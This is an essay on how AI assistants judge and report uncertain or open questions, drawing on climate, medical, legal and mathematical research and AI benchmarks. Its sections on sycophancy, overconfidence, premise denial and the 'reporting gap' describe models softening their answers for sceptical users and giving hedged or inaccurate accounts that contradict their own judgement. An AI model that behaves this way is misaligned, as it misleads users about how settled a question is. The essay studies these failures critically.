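The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, has its authors judge evidence and agreement separately. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines three ratings for evidence (limited, medium or robust) and three for agreement (low, medium or high). Authors combine these ratings into one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. No formula determines the level, so they also have to write down their reasons. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, they should report those two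 ratings without a confidence level.

In IPCC reports, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, and "about as likely as not" between 33% and 66%. Authors may not use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. A scientist with no idea whether rainfall in a region will rise or fall should say that instead. This rule distinguishes ignorance from chance, which the uncertainty formulas can't do when a model gives 50% in both cases. Authors may also state a finding as fact when the evidence is overwhelming, as the IPCC did in 2021 when it called human influence on warming "unequivocal".

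Janzwood (2020), in *Confident, likely, or both?*, notes complaints that authors applied the scale inconsistently and that the differences between its sets of terms remain unclear.

In medicine, many reviewers use GRADE, which rates the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers lower the rating for problems such as bias, inconsistent results or too few patients, and can raise it for, say, a very large effect. A low rating means that the true effect may differ substantially from the estimate, not that the effect is small. Because different problems can produce the same rating, an assistant that reports "low certainty" should add the reason.

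The US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel that advises on screening and other preventive care, marks open questions with an I grade, which means that the evidence is insufficient to weigh the benefits against the harms. It recommends services graded A or B, suggests offering those graded C selectively, and recommends against those graded D. In 2018 the Task Force gave a D to PSA blood tests for prostate cancer in men aged 70 and over. In 2023 it gave an I to skin cancer checks by a clinician for people without symptoms. An assistant that said only that the panel recommends neither would be accurate but would mislead anyone deciding about a skin check, because the panel hasn't concluded that skin checks do no good.

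### Thin evidence, conflicting results and divided experts

There are too few good studies to show whether the skin check prevents deaths. Reading the existing ones more closely won't help much, so answering the question will require a better study.

Results can also conflict when the evidence is plentiful. In 2018 the team behind the Planck satellite calculated from ancient light that the universe is expanding at about 67 kilometres per second per megaparsec (a megaparsec is about 3.3 million light years). In 2022 a team that measured exploding stars got about 73. Both margins of error were about one or less, so chance is an unlikely explanation. More measurements of the same kind may only repeat the conflict, so it is more useful to look for an error in one of the methods or a gap in the theory that connects them.

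Experts are divided when they draw different conclusions from much the same evidence. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classed the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic to humans. Later that year the European Food Safety Authority called it unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard. The agencies weighed the animal studies differently, and the European agency also used unpublished company studies. An assistant can explain why the agencies differ, but it can't settle the question by choosing the more famous one.

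Medical reviews also distinguish a treatment that makes no difference from one whose effect is still unknown. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) uses 284 questions about whether a treatment raised or lowered some outcome, drawn from the conclusions of 100 reviews by Cochrane, a network of volunteer reviewers. Besides "higher" and "lower", the possible answers were "no difference", "uncertain effect" for analyses that reached no definite conclusion, and "insufficient data" for comparisons that no study had adequately examined. A patient told that "there's no evidence it works" can't tell which of these three the doctor means.

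Later evidence may change even an answer of "no difference". One of the questions is whether a device that closes a hole in the heart prevents strokes better than drug treatment does. The answer, from a 2015 review, is "no difference", but trials published in 2017 found that the device did prevent strokes in some patients.

### How well models judge the strength of evidence

*CLIMATEX* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2023) tests whether language models can identify the confidence levels that the IPCC assigns to its statements. It collects 8,094 statements from the IPCC's latest reports and removes the confidence level that follows each one. Models had to choose among low, medium, high and very high for a sample of 300. (The reports contain almost no statements with very low confidence.) GPT-4 did best, with 47% correct when given four examples. Three people with no expertise in climate science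 averaged about 36%, and guessing would give 25%.

The models consistently overstated the certainty of statements that the IPCC had given low or medium confidence, which are the ones readers most need to be warned about. The models were about twice as good at telling confidence levels apart in the one report published before GPT-3.5's training cutoff, which may partly be because that report was in their training data.

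Two years later the same team tested newer models. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 48.7%, hardly better than GPT-4 in 2023. Gemini 2.5 Flash became more overconfident when allowed to reason at greater length, both on the climate statements and on IARC's ratings of cancer hazards. But with a search engine, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 89.3%.

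That jump probably doesn't show better judgement. The statements come from public reports that print the rating right after each statement, so a model that found the statement could copy its rating. When an expert panel has rated a claim, an assistant should still look up the rating and repeat it, along with its date, since the IPCC is already preparing its next full assessment. For claims that no panel has rated, the score without search is the better guide, though it dates from 2025.

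Polzak and colleagues tested something closer to judgement by giving 24 models the studies behind each Cochrane conclusion, though often only as abstracts. The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62.4% of the questions. Accuracy fell as the certainty of the evidence fell, and all the models gave too much weight to weak studies. The findings concern models from 2025, but an assistant that accepts the claims of every abstract it reads will report open questions as settled.

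### Do models know more about the evidence than they say?

Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, tested whether models hold information about the strength of clinical evidence that they don't express. He compiled 45,134 clinical claims from six public sources and put 20,611 of them on a four-level scale from high to very low. He ran 22 open-weight models on them, ranging from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters and including general, medical and reasoning models.

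For each model he trained a linear probe, the same kind of tool that Ahdritz and colleagues used, to read the grade from the model's internal activity at the end of a claim. The median AUC was 71.8 out of 100, where guessing would score 50. He also asked the models to state the grade. Six models didn't give usable answers. The other 16 had a median accuracy of 22.2%, slightly below the 25% expected from random guessing among four grades, while the probes got about 47%. Showing the models eight graded examples didn't help.

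The gap of about 25 percentage points is less impressive than it looks. Nearly half the test claims were graded "low", so a program that always answered "low" would have scored 48.5%, more than the typical probe. The probes were also trained on 14,425 graded claims, while the models were given at most eight.

The grades are also a problem. About 96% of them come from a database of trial reports. Tayebi Arasteh sorted the trials into three bands by risk of bias and graded them, from best to worst, moderate, low and very low. A model could not infer that even an excellent trial would be graded no higher than moderate. His scale also converts both the Task Force's D and I grades to "very low", although a D reports a conclusion and an I reports the lack of one. This affects few claims, but a model trained on such labels would learn to confuse a settled negative answer with an open question.

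It is fairer to compare how well the probes and the models' stated grades rank the claims. The probes partly recovered the right order, with a median rank correlation of 0.34 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match). The stated grades had a correlation of about zero without examples and 0.08 with them. So the models did fail to express information that a probe could recover.

However, the probe recovered mostly vocabulary. A simple classifier that only counted words and fragments of words scored 78.9, better than the typical probe, and adding the model's internal activity didn't improve its score. A probe trained on two of the grading systems scored 52.0 on a third, which is close to guessing. If the probes were detecting an understanding of clinical evidence, larger models and medical models should have done better, but the best probe came from the smallest model, and medical models had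 no advantage. Lacombe and colleagues got a similar result in 2025, when a small classifier trained on IPCC statements scored 53.7%, above every large model without search.

Tayebi Arasteh also tested whether the probes were just detecting true claims. On a set of claims chosen so that grade and truth were unrelated, the direction in the model's activity that tracked the grade predicted truth no better than chance. This result is only suggestive, because he had assigned many of the grades in that set by a rough rule. The distinction between grade and truth matters in medicine because strong evidence can mislead. His corpus includes 395 practices that were standard until a randomised trial overturned them.

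A probe or a word counter could still flag weakly supported claims for a human to check. The probes' median AUC at that task was 69.2, and a text classifier did about as well. The study is also a good reason to distrust evidence grades that small open models make up when asked, though it didn't test the commercial models most people use.

Training can make a model's confidence follow the evidence more closely. In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) trained four models to estimate how likely they were to answer correctly from the evidence they were given. In clinical diagnosis and in questions that combine several facts, this cut the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, by up to 60%. The models' confidence also depended on which evidence was present, not only on how much. These questions all had answers, so low confidence would give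 a doctor reason to order another test, but it wouldn't show whether any test could resolve the question.

### When search results disagree

An assistant that searches the web will often find sources that give different answers, and only some of those differences mean that a question is open. In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark at Google to test whether models respond suitably to each kind of difference. Two annotators classified the relation between the search results for each of 458 queries, with about nine results per query, and a third reviewed the labels.

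The percentages in this table show how often Gemini 2.5 Flash, in reasoning mode, gave the kind of response Cattan and colleagues wanted.

| Relation between the sources | Queries | Wanted response | Plain prompt | Model classifies the conflict, then answers | Model receives the correct type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | A direct answer without added doubt | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
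| Complementary information | 115 | One answer that combines the parts | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 115 | A neutral summary of the debate | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |
| Outdated information | 62 | The latest answer | 74.2% (with misinformation) | 75.8% | 80.3% |
| Misinformation | 5 | An answer from reliable sources only | (as above) | (as above) | (as above) |

With a plain prompt, the model did far worse on queries where the sources really disagreed than on any other type. It tended to present only one view, or to favor one strongly among several. Having it name the type of conflict before answering doubled its score on these queries but slightly lowered its score where the sources agreed. When models failed on queries where the sources agreed, they often expressed doubt or listed alternatives unnecessarily.

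Models can evidently write a suitable answer once they have the right type, but they have trouble identifying that type. The best model in the classification test picked the correct type 65.3% of the time. Another model judged the responses and agreed with people on 89% of a sample, so small differences in the table mean little.

The category for conflicting opinions, which calls for a neutral summary, is too broad for science. It includes both "Are humans fundamentally good or evil?" and "Is paracetamol more effective than placebo?" No study will settle the first question, but many trials have tested paracetamol. They found it no better than placebo for acute low back pain and better than placebo for pain after surgery. An assistant that summarised these findings as a debate would be inventing a disagreement, because the question doesn't specify the type of pain and the trials can all be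 right.

### Reconciling contradictory laboratory reports

*When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (Zeevi, Jensen and Strome, 2026) tests whether models can work out which findings to compare. In its invented scenario, 12 laboratories have run overlapping experiments, but a copying error has reversed every result in some laboratories' records, so that increases appear as decreases. The model has to identify those laboratories.

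If two laboratories ran the same experiment and reported the same direction, either both records are reversed or neither is. If they reported opposite directions, exactly one record is reversed. Each case had 22 such comparisons, plus two laboratories whose status the model already had, for 24 constraints in all. No answer satisfied all 24. One satisfied 23, another 22, and the rest at most 21.

The team then rewrote the puzzle as scientific reports. In one version, the answer that satisfied only 22 constraints fitted expected biology much better. In another, they reversed both reports of selected experiments, which removed that advantage without changing the logic. Each model tried 48 cases.

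| What the model received | GPT-5.6 Sol found the best answer | Claude Opus 5 found the best answer |
|---|---|---|
| The constraints, stated directly | 90% | 96% |
| Reports in which expected biology favours the runner-up | 65% | 27% |
| Reports in which expected biology favours neither answer | 77% | 79% |
| Reports favouring the runner-up, plus a request to formalise the problem | 88% | 44% |
| The same, plus a sentence saying that two laboratories ran each experiment | 85% | 92% |

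Claude Opus 5 could solve the puzzle but usually chose the biologically expected answer when the reports pointed to it. Claude Sonnet 5 never found the best answer in that version, compared with 69% of the time in the neutral cases. GPT-5.6 Sol was less affected, and neither the framing nor the extra sentence had a statistically significant effect on its results.

It is reasonable to give weight to established biology, since a surprising result is often a mistake. Zeevi and colleagues don't claim that following the constraints is always better science. In this task, though, the prompt allowed for one inconsistent comparison, and the expected answer required more than one. The records were also synthetic, and a model had proposed the expected directions.

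An assistant with the same tendency could explain away a finding that contradicts the textbook and so report an open question as settled. Claude Opus 5 improved after one added sentence, which suggests that an assistant could guard against this by listing which studies measured the same thing under the same conditions before reporting whether they conflict.

### False balance

An assistant could also overcorrect. If its developer trained it to present two sides whenever sources differ, it would do better on the queries where Gemini failed, but it would also give fringe views the same standing as well-tested findings. This error is called false balance, and critics of science journalism complained about it long before chatbots existed.

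Sycophancy may lead models to present false balance to doubtful users. Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, tested three small open models for this with questions on climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. Each question came from a user who was neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical. Cheon collected 135,000 replies and measured how often they contained phrases that assert the consensus, hedge, or present two equal sides.

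None of the models responded with false balance. On climate, Llama's use of consensus phrases roughly tripled when the user was strongly sceptical. Qwen's rose moderately while its tone softened, and Mistral's barely changed. Phrase counts are a crude measure, but a separate judge also found Llama's reply to the sceptic more assertive than its reply to the neutral user in 63.6% of pairs.

The results were less reassuring for vaccines, where Llama rebutted myths less firmly when the user was sceptical. In five-turn climate conversations with growing pressure from the user, Llama corrected myths more firmly but stated basic facts less firmly. Those longer tests used few questions, and all three models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so larger assistants may behave differently.

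Cheon's work suggests checking whether an assistant gives a sceptic and a believer the same account of how settled a climate question is, since a user's doubt is not evidence about the climate. A model that becomes more certain when challenged fails this check too, even if its conclusion is correct.

### Telling a live dispute from a fringe one

None of these tests shows whether a model can tell live scientific disputes from fringe ones. Cheon used only settled questions, and CONFLICTS has just five cases of misinformation. A proper test would mix both kinds of dispute and require a different answer for each.

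An assistant can start by searching for evidence on both sides of a question. *Contradiction to Consensus* (Biswas and Uzuner, 2026) describes a system that takes a claim, writes its negation, and searches Wikipedia, the medical database PubMed and Google for both. A model then judges the claim separately on each source's evidence, and the system compares the model's confidence across sources. On biomedical claims, the best versions were right about 62% of the time.

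Writing a correct negation is hard. For "A deficiency of vitamin B12 increases homocysteine", the system searched for "A surplus of vitamin B12 decreases homocysteine", but both could be true. For a claim that 5% of deaths around birth are due to low birth weight, it wrote that 95% are not, which restates the claim. Disagreement between the sources is also ambiguous, because Wikipedia may lack an article on a specialised topic. A search for the denial of almost any well-known finding will also turn up pages that deny it.

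Who disagrees, and what evidence they offer, is therefore a better guide than the number of pages on each side. The glyphosate question is open because two scientific agencies examined the studies and published opposite conclusions with reasons. An official position without such reasons is weaker evidence. In November 2025, for instance, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its website to say that studies had not ruled out a link between infant vaccines and autism. An assistant that only counted agencies might have reclassified the question as open that day. But the new web page didn't change the findings of Hviid and colleagues, whose 2019 study followed more than 650,000 Danish children and found no increase in autism after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine.

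The assistant also has to check exactly what the experts dispute. Climate scientists agree that human activity is warming the planet, but they are less sure how much warming would follow from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The IPCC's likely range in 2021 was 2.5 to 4 °C. Someone can quote a real argument about that range as if it cast doubt on whether humans are causing the warming. An accurate answer would state the human cause as fact and give the range for how much warming a doubling would bring.

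Sometimes the minority is right, as the 395 overturned medical practices show. An assistant that treated every departure from standard practice as fringe would have dismissed the doctors who doubted those practices before the decisive trials. If every guideline still recommends a treatment but one good trial contradicts them, the assistant should report both the recommendation and the trial.

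## Checking that the question is still open

"Nobody knows yet" is a claim about everyone, including people who have published since the model's training data ended. A model's memory can support, at most, the claim that nobody knew at its training cutoff. A remembered answer is usually less likely to be out of date, because a sound proof from 2025 is still sound and most statutes stay in force from year to year, whereas an open question can be resolved at any time.

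For some questions, such as how many planets the universe contains, the time since a model's cutoff hardly matters. But a model can't tell from memory which faster-moving questions have since been resolved, and it may have only a rough idea of when its information ends. Developers publish cutoff dates, but Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) point out in *FinCutBench* that these vary in scope and definition. They instead measure when a model's knowledge ends, using 200 multiple-choice questions for each month about financial facts that first became public that month. Because knowledge can fade over several months, their method models accuracy as a high level, then a decline, then a low level. A model may therefore know one ruling from the last months before its cutoff but not another from the same week.

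### How fast questions close

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, many of which were due to apply from August 2, 2026. A model with a January 2026 cutoff could correctly have told a company that nobody knew yet whether the August date would hold. That answer would now be wrong. The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, and moves the duties to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. A model with an older cutoff would instead wrongly give August 2026 as settled law.

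A model's knowledge of which mathematical problems are open now goes out of date faster than it used to. According to AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, which tracked conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia until 2020, notable conjectures had a half-life of about 100 years. At that rate, about one conjecture on a list of 100 would be resolved every 17 months. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in about six months of 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The two lists differ, so the comparison is rough. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis in November of that year with internal Claude models. An assistant that had checked all 100 problems on djbinder's list at the start of those six months and repeated its findings at the end would have been wrong about nearly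 a third of them.

A recent source can be out of date too. *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (September 2026) says that "VP versus VNP remains open", referring to an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem. On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs that VP and VNP are different, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. An assistant that found only the September paper would wrongly report that the question is still open, even if it quoted the paper accurately.

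Questions occasionally reopen. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published results on 372 open problems, with full solutions to 63% of them. By October 10 the company had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). Anyone who had marked those three problems as solved on the first day had to mark them as open again, unless somebody else had a proof.

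### The Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of questions in papers and letters before he died in 1996. The mathematician Thomas Bloom had trouble tracking which ones had been solved, so in 2023 he started a website that lists them as open or solved. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that he changed 111 problems from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025. Some of those had been solved years before anyone reported the solutions to the site.

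On October 12, 2025, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI posted that GPT-5 Pro had "solved" Erdős Problem 339 by finding that it had been solved 20 years earlier, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. His colleague Mark Sellke and the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney then used the model to find published solutions to nine other problems that the Erdős Problems site listed as open. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, later announced that "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdös problems", in a post that has since disappeared but is quoted in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* (Olson, 2025).

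Bloom called Weil's claim "a dramatic misrepresentation". He said that "open" on his site meant only that "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it", as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025). Weil had taken it to mean that nobody knew of a solution. An assistant that repeats "open" from a web page makes the same mistake.

Bloom had missed the solutions because few of the papers were presented as answers to Erdős. One that settled Problem 515 was about a more general question, used different vocabulary, and mentioned neither Erdős nor his problem. The answer to Problem 1043 was a brief remark between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the argument was in an earlier paper in German. A search for the wording of either problem would probably have missed its solution.

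Google DeepMind ran into the same difficulty that December. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes running a research agent on all 700 problems that the site then listed as open. Human experts checked the output and found 13 answers that correctly addressed the problem Erdős had meant. The literature already contained solutions to nine of those 13 problems. The team had at one point counted nine new solutions, but further searching and advice from outside experts reduced that to four. They found it harder to establish that a solution was new than to check that it was correct. Problem 397 turned out to be a variant of a question from a 2012 selection test for the Chinese olympiad team. Another group found that an example published in 1947 had disproved Problem 707 decades before Erdős posed it.

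The agent was most likely to succeed on problems that were easy or already solved, so the 13 are not a fair sample of the 700 and therefore don't show that nine in 13 of the site's open labels were wrong. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) makes a related point about calling 13 in 700 a success rate, noting that nobody had separately checked that each of the 700 was open.

Even people who knew about the October episode mistook a solved problem for an open one. On Christmas morning, Kevin Barreto posted a solution to Problem 333 that he and Liam Price believed was the first solution of an Erdős problem by a language model alone. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved it himself in a 1977 paper. Barreto, who said he had now made this mistake twice, asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully. AI has also helped with such searches. By the count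 that Scientific American cites, AI tools had helped move about 100 Erdős problems into the solved column since October 2025, mostly by finding papers.

A "solved" label can also be wrong because only some versions of the question have been answered. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a problem about the density of certain sets of numbers, where "density" has several technical meanings. An AI system settled the problem for two of them, and the site now marks it as solved, but it's still open for a third. An assistant therefore has to check whether the question that was answered is the one the user asked, as it does when a search about business accounts turns up a ruling on consumer accounts.

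### How collections of open problems establish status

Researchers who collect open problems to test AI vary widely in how much they check that each problem is still open, so "open" means something different in each collection.

For *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) drew 500 unsolved questions from about three million unanswered ones on 80 sites of the Stack Exchange network, where users answer one another's questions. They first kept the 33,916 that were at least two years old and had no answers at all, plenty of views and many votes. Language models screened these for clarity and difficulty, and human reviewers made the final selection.

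The age and popularity rules make it likely that capable people saw each question and couldn't answer it. This is decent evidence that the question is hard, but weaker evidence that nobody knows the answer. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that somebody may have solved a question elsewhere. Some of the questions ask for the title of a science fiction book from part of its plot, which the book's author would know. The team later checks whether questions have received accepted answers, and may replace those that have.

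*OpenProblemBench* contains 82 problems taken from research papers. Its team reviewed those papers and later ones, and found no complete solution to any of the problems "at the time of curation". Four AI judges later reviewed GPT-6-Astra's attempts and rated between nine and 15 of them as full solutions. If the lowest count is right, about one in nine of the problems was solved while the benchmark was in use.

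*OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) collects 12,151 problem records from 62 sources and gives each one a status and the date on which the source's claim applied. It labels 50.7% of them "open" and 46.0% "unassessed", and most of the rest are partly solved. The "unassessed" label covers, for example, problems from old workshop lists, which show only what was open when the workshop met. Labelling all the unassessed problems "open" would have nearly doubled the number of open problems without any new evidence.

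Even the "open" label in this collection only reflects the source's claim. Yao and colleagues checked the problems they used for testing more carefully, with a second reviewer trying to overturn the status of each new one. When they rechecked an earlier set of 90, they removed two supposedly solved problems, one because its answer was already in the literature and the other because somebody had refuted the solution. They also found that four of the open problems had closed in 2026.

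An assistant could use "unassessed" in much the same way. If its only evidence is a list from 2015, it has reason to think the question was open then, and should say that it hasn't established the current status. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) records a review date for some entries but warns that the date "does not promise that the literature has been checked since then".

Adamczewski and Bloom describe their 68 problems as open "as of August 2026". OpenAI's October release solved many of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), but the description is still true because it includes the date.

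### What a failed search shows

When an assistant searches for a ruling or a study and finds nothing, the probability that the question is still open depends on how likely the search was to find an answer if one existed, and on how likely it seemed before the search that the question was open. Statisticians call that second likelihood the prior probability.

Take 100 questions like the user's, and suppose that 60 are open and 40 have an answer somewhere. A search that finds existing answers 80% of the time will find 32 of the 40 and miss eight. It will also find nothing for the 60 open questions. So it comes back empty 68 times, and in 60 of those cases the question really is open:

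0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.6 / 0.68 ≈ 0.88

Finding nothing raised the probability that the question is open from 60% to about 88%. The next table shows the result for other starting probabilities.

| Probability that the question is open before the search | After a failed search that finds 50% of existing answers | After one that finds 80% | After one that finds 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 56% | 83% |
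| 60% | 75% | 88% | 97% |
| 90% | 95% | 98% | 99% |

The top row is the dangerous case for an assistant. Most questions people ask have an answer, so the prior probability that a question is open is often low. After a decent search that finds nothing, the question may still be nearly as likely to be settled as open.

A second search that uses the same words on the same websites will tend to miss the same papers, so its failure adds little evidence that the question is still open. If the second search had an independent 80% chance of finding each of the eight missed answers, another failure would raise the probability that the question is open from 88% to about 97%. A search in another field's vocabulary, or in a database that the first one didn't cover, is more informative than a repeat of the first.

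The 80% is only an assumption, though a developer could measure the real figure by running the search on questions known to have answers. The experiments in *OpenFrontiers* give a rough idea. Yao and colleagues gave AI agents 40 recently solved problems and asked for formal proofs. No agent solved more than seven without the web, but the best solved 27 with it, nearly always after fetching the published solution. If a search found answers at that rate, a failed search would raise the probability that the question is still open from 60% to 82%. The true rate for those agents may be higher, since they also had to produce a proof that passed a computer check. But the rate may be lower for more obscure answers, since a remark in a paper from 1961 is much harder to find than a solution published in 2026.

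The calculation also assumes that the search never returns a false answer to an open question. But an assistant may mistake a ruling on a related point or a flawed proof for the answer, so it has to read what it finds.

### "I could not find it" and "it does not exist"

A search of old material can't find anything newer, so in the calculation the 80% becomes zero and a failed search leaves the probability at 60%. A model that treats its training data as complete may say that a recent ruling or product doesn't exist.

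Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DECLINECRAFT*, tested for this error with the video game Minecraft, whose developers keep adding features. They gave models access to a fan-written encyclopedia of the game as it stood on March 31, 2025, then asked 300 questions about things the encyclopedia documented only later, mixed with 700 that the old pages could answer. One of the 300 was how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The answer is four, but the old pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor.

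Gemma 4 31B replied that the material did not contain the answer and that answering would require knowing whether copper horse armor existed. Llama 3.3 70B, without the encyclopedia, made up a figure of eight points. Qwen3 32B stated that copper horse armor "is not a recognized item in the game" and would therefore provide no points. Thakur and colleagues call this a premise denial and count it as a failure, even if the claim happens to be true, because nothing available to the model could support it.

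Across 27 models, some of them in two settings, the share of these questions on which a model properly acknowledged that it lacked the answer was:

| What the model could use | Average share |
|---|---|
| Its training only | 17.1% |
| One search of the old encyclopedia | 56.4% |
| The same search, plus up to two more if the model wanted them | 46.4% |

One search helped a great deal, probably because it gave the model the relevant pages, which didn't mention the item. Letting the model search again undid some of the benefit and barely improved its answers to the other 700 questions. In one case, GPT-OSS 120B replied after one search that it had no information about a creature called the Sulfur Cube. After searching further, it found a passage about Magma Cubes and answered from that. Thakur and colleagues can't say whether the general decline was caused by the extra searches, the extra text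 or the prompt offering more searches.

Thinking before answering didn't help models that had no search tool. Among 13 models that could run with or without thinking, it significantly reduced proper acknowledgements in eight and increased them in none. Premise denials mostly replaced the lost acknowledgements.

The test covers one game, and the prompt didn't mention that the game might contain newer items, so a reminder might prevent many of the denials. Most of the models were open-weight, so the results may not hold for the strongest commercial systems. The mistake would matter more in law. Someone who asks about a statute passed last month probably knows that it exists and will distrust an assistant that denies it. Thakur and colleagues point out that another AI agent that receives the same denial as input may not notice the error.

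"No court has ruled on this" is also a claim that something doesn't exist. Unlike the Qwen model's denial, it can be justified, provided the assistant has searched the places where a ruling would appear and can name the date its search runs up to.

### A check in four steps

The business owner's question about privilege shows what the check involves.

1. **Search for an answer.** The assistant should look for a ruling on business AI accounts, not for somebody who says there isn't one. It should try the terms a judge might use, such as "waiver" and "disclosure to a third party", as well as hers. When Sellke and Sawhney looked for solutions to the Erdős problems, they told GPT-5 to search even though the website called the problems open.

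2. **Date the sources.** Haynes Boone's statement that no court had yet ruled on the distinction can't cover anything after the day the firm published it. The assistant should search again for decisions since then. If an old source and a new one disagree, it should find out whether the later one replaced the earlier, which models don't always manage, as Cattan and colleagues found.

3. **Look for pending decisions.** These include appeals, bills, draft rules and trials that are still recruiting patients. For the business owner, the most useful would be an appeal in one of the cases about AI chats. In the fair-use litigation, it would be the ruling that OpenAI and its opponents are waiting for in New York. A scheduled hearing or an expected completion date also tells the user when to check again.

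4. **State the date.** The assistant should give the date of its search and name the courts or databases it covered. If one of them was weeks behind, the earlier date is the honest one for that source. Without a search tool, all it has is its training cutoff, and it should tell her that a court may have ruled since.

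## From the model's judgement to the words of its answer

An assistant can check a question properly, conclude that it is open, and still write an answer that leaves the user thinking it is mostly settled. GPT-6-Sol did this when it described the question about privacy decisions as "substantially" studied. Zyskind used 40 research questions from newly accepted papers to measure how often this happens.

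Each model received every question in two separate sessions. In one, a user who was about to start a project asked whether anyone had already studied the question, and the model answered freely. In the other, the model had to reply yes or no and give the probability that a prior study existed. Both replies were based on the papers the model had found for its free answer, so different evidence can't explain a difference between them.

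Two other models then labelled each ordinary answer "studied", "hedged" or "open". An answer counted as open only if it stated that nobody had studied the question and described earlier work in a way that fitted that statement. Hedged answers included those that called the question open but credited earlier papers with most of the work. The formula is

reporting gap = percentage of direct judgements that the question is unstudied − percentage of ordinary answers labelled open

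For GPT-6-Astra, that is 98 − 8 = 90 percentage points. The last two columns of the table come from a second test, in which every model received the papers Astra had found.

| System | Judged the question unstudied | Ordinary answer was plainly open | Reporting gap (points) | Plainly open, same papers for all | Plainly open after the repair, same papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 98% | 8% | 90 | 30% | 95% |
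| GPT-6-Sol | 100% | 38% | 62 | 57% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 35% | 57 | 38% | 82% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 100% | 70% | 30 | 72% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98% | 68% | 30 | 75% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 48% | 30 | 42% | 85% |

A small gap doesn't necessarily mean a good assistant. Luna and Opus have the same gap, but Luna's judgements were always right and Opus's were wrong about a fifth of the time.

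The ordinary answers rarely claimed that somebody had already studied the question. They hedged instead, mainly when the question was open. For questions that a published paper answered, 88% to 100% of ordinary answers said so plainly when that paper was available.

On the 40 open questions, the ordinary answers made 43 claims that a cited paper either answered the question or differed from it in only one core part, such as the method or the setting. Hedging would be fair if earlier papers had largely answered the questions, but a separate check of the papers found 34 of these claims wrong. When Zyskind asked the models to check the papers, they rejected 31 of the 34.

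Part of the gap may come from how Zyskind measured it. A yes-or-no question doesn't allow the answer "partly", so a model can correctly answer no and also correctly report that somebody came close. AI models labelled the answers, disagreeing with each other on roughly one in five or fewer, and no human checked the labels. These problems could explain some of a 30-point gap, but probably not most of a 90-point one.

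### The effect of a closely related paper

To find out what causes the hedging, Zyskind took questions that published papers had answered, changed one or two core parts of each, and kept the new versions for which searches found no answer. The models received 40 of these open questions, each with the original paper and three others on the same topic. They hedged in 61% of their ordinary answers. When Zyskind replaced the original paper with another that shared only the topic, hedging fell to 33%. In their direct judgements, the models still called the questions open 91% of the time, down from 97% with the original paper.

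Some of the hedging was reasonable. A researcher should hear about a study that differs from the proposed one in a single respect, and the models' claims about such near matches were mostly right. Their claims were mostly wrong when the studies differed in two respects.

Removing the paper also helped less when the model could recall it from training. Hedging then fell by 14 points, compared with 47 when the model couldn't. The Anthropic models could recall most of the removed papers, and their hedging hardly changed. Developers therefore can't rely on filtering search results to solve the problem.

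Zyskind tested research questions, most of them about machine learning. The same thing could easily happen in law, where for an open question there is usually a well-known ruling on a related one. An assistant that finds *Heppner* might tell the business owner that courts have "largely addressed" whether AI chats are privileged, though that ruling concerned a consumer account.

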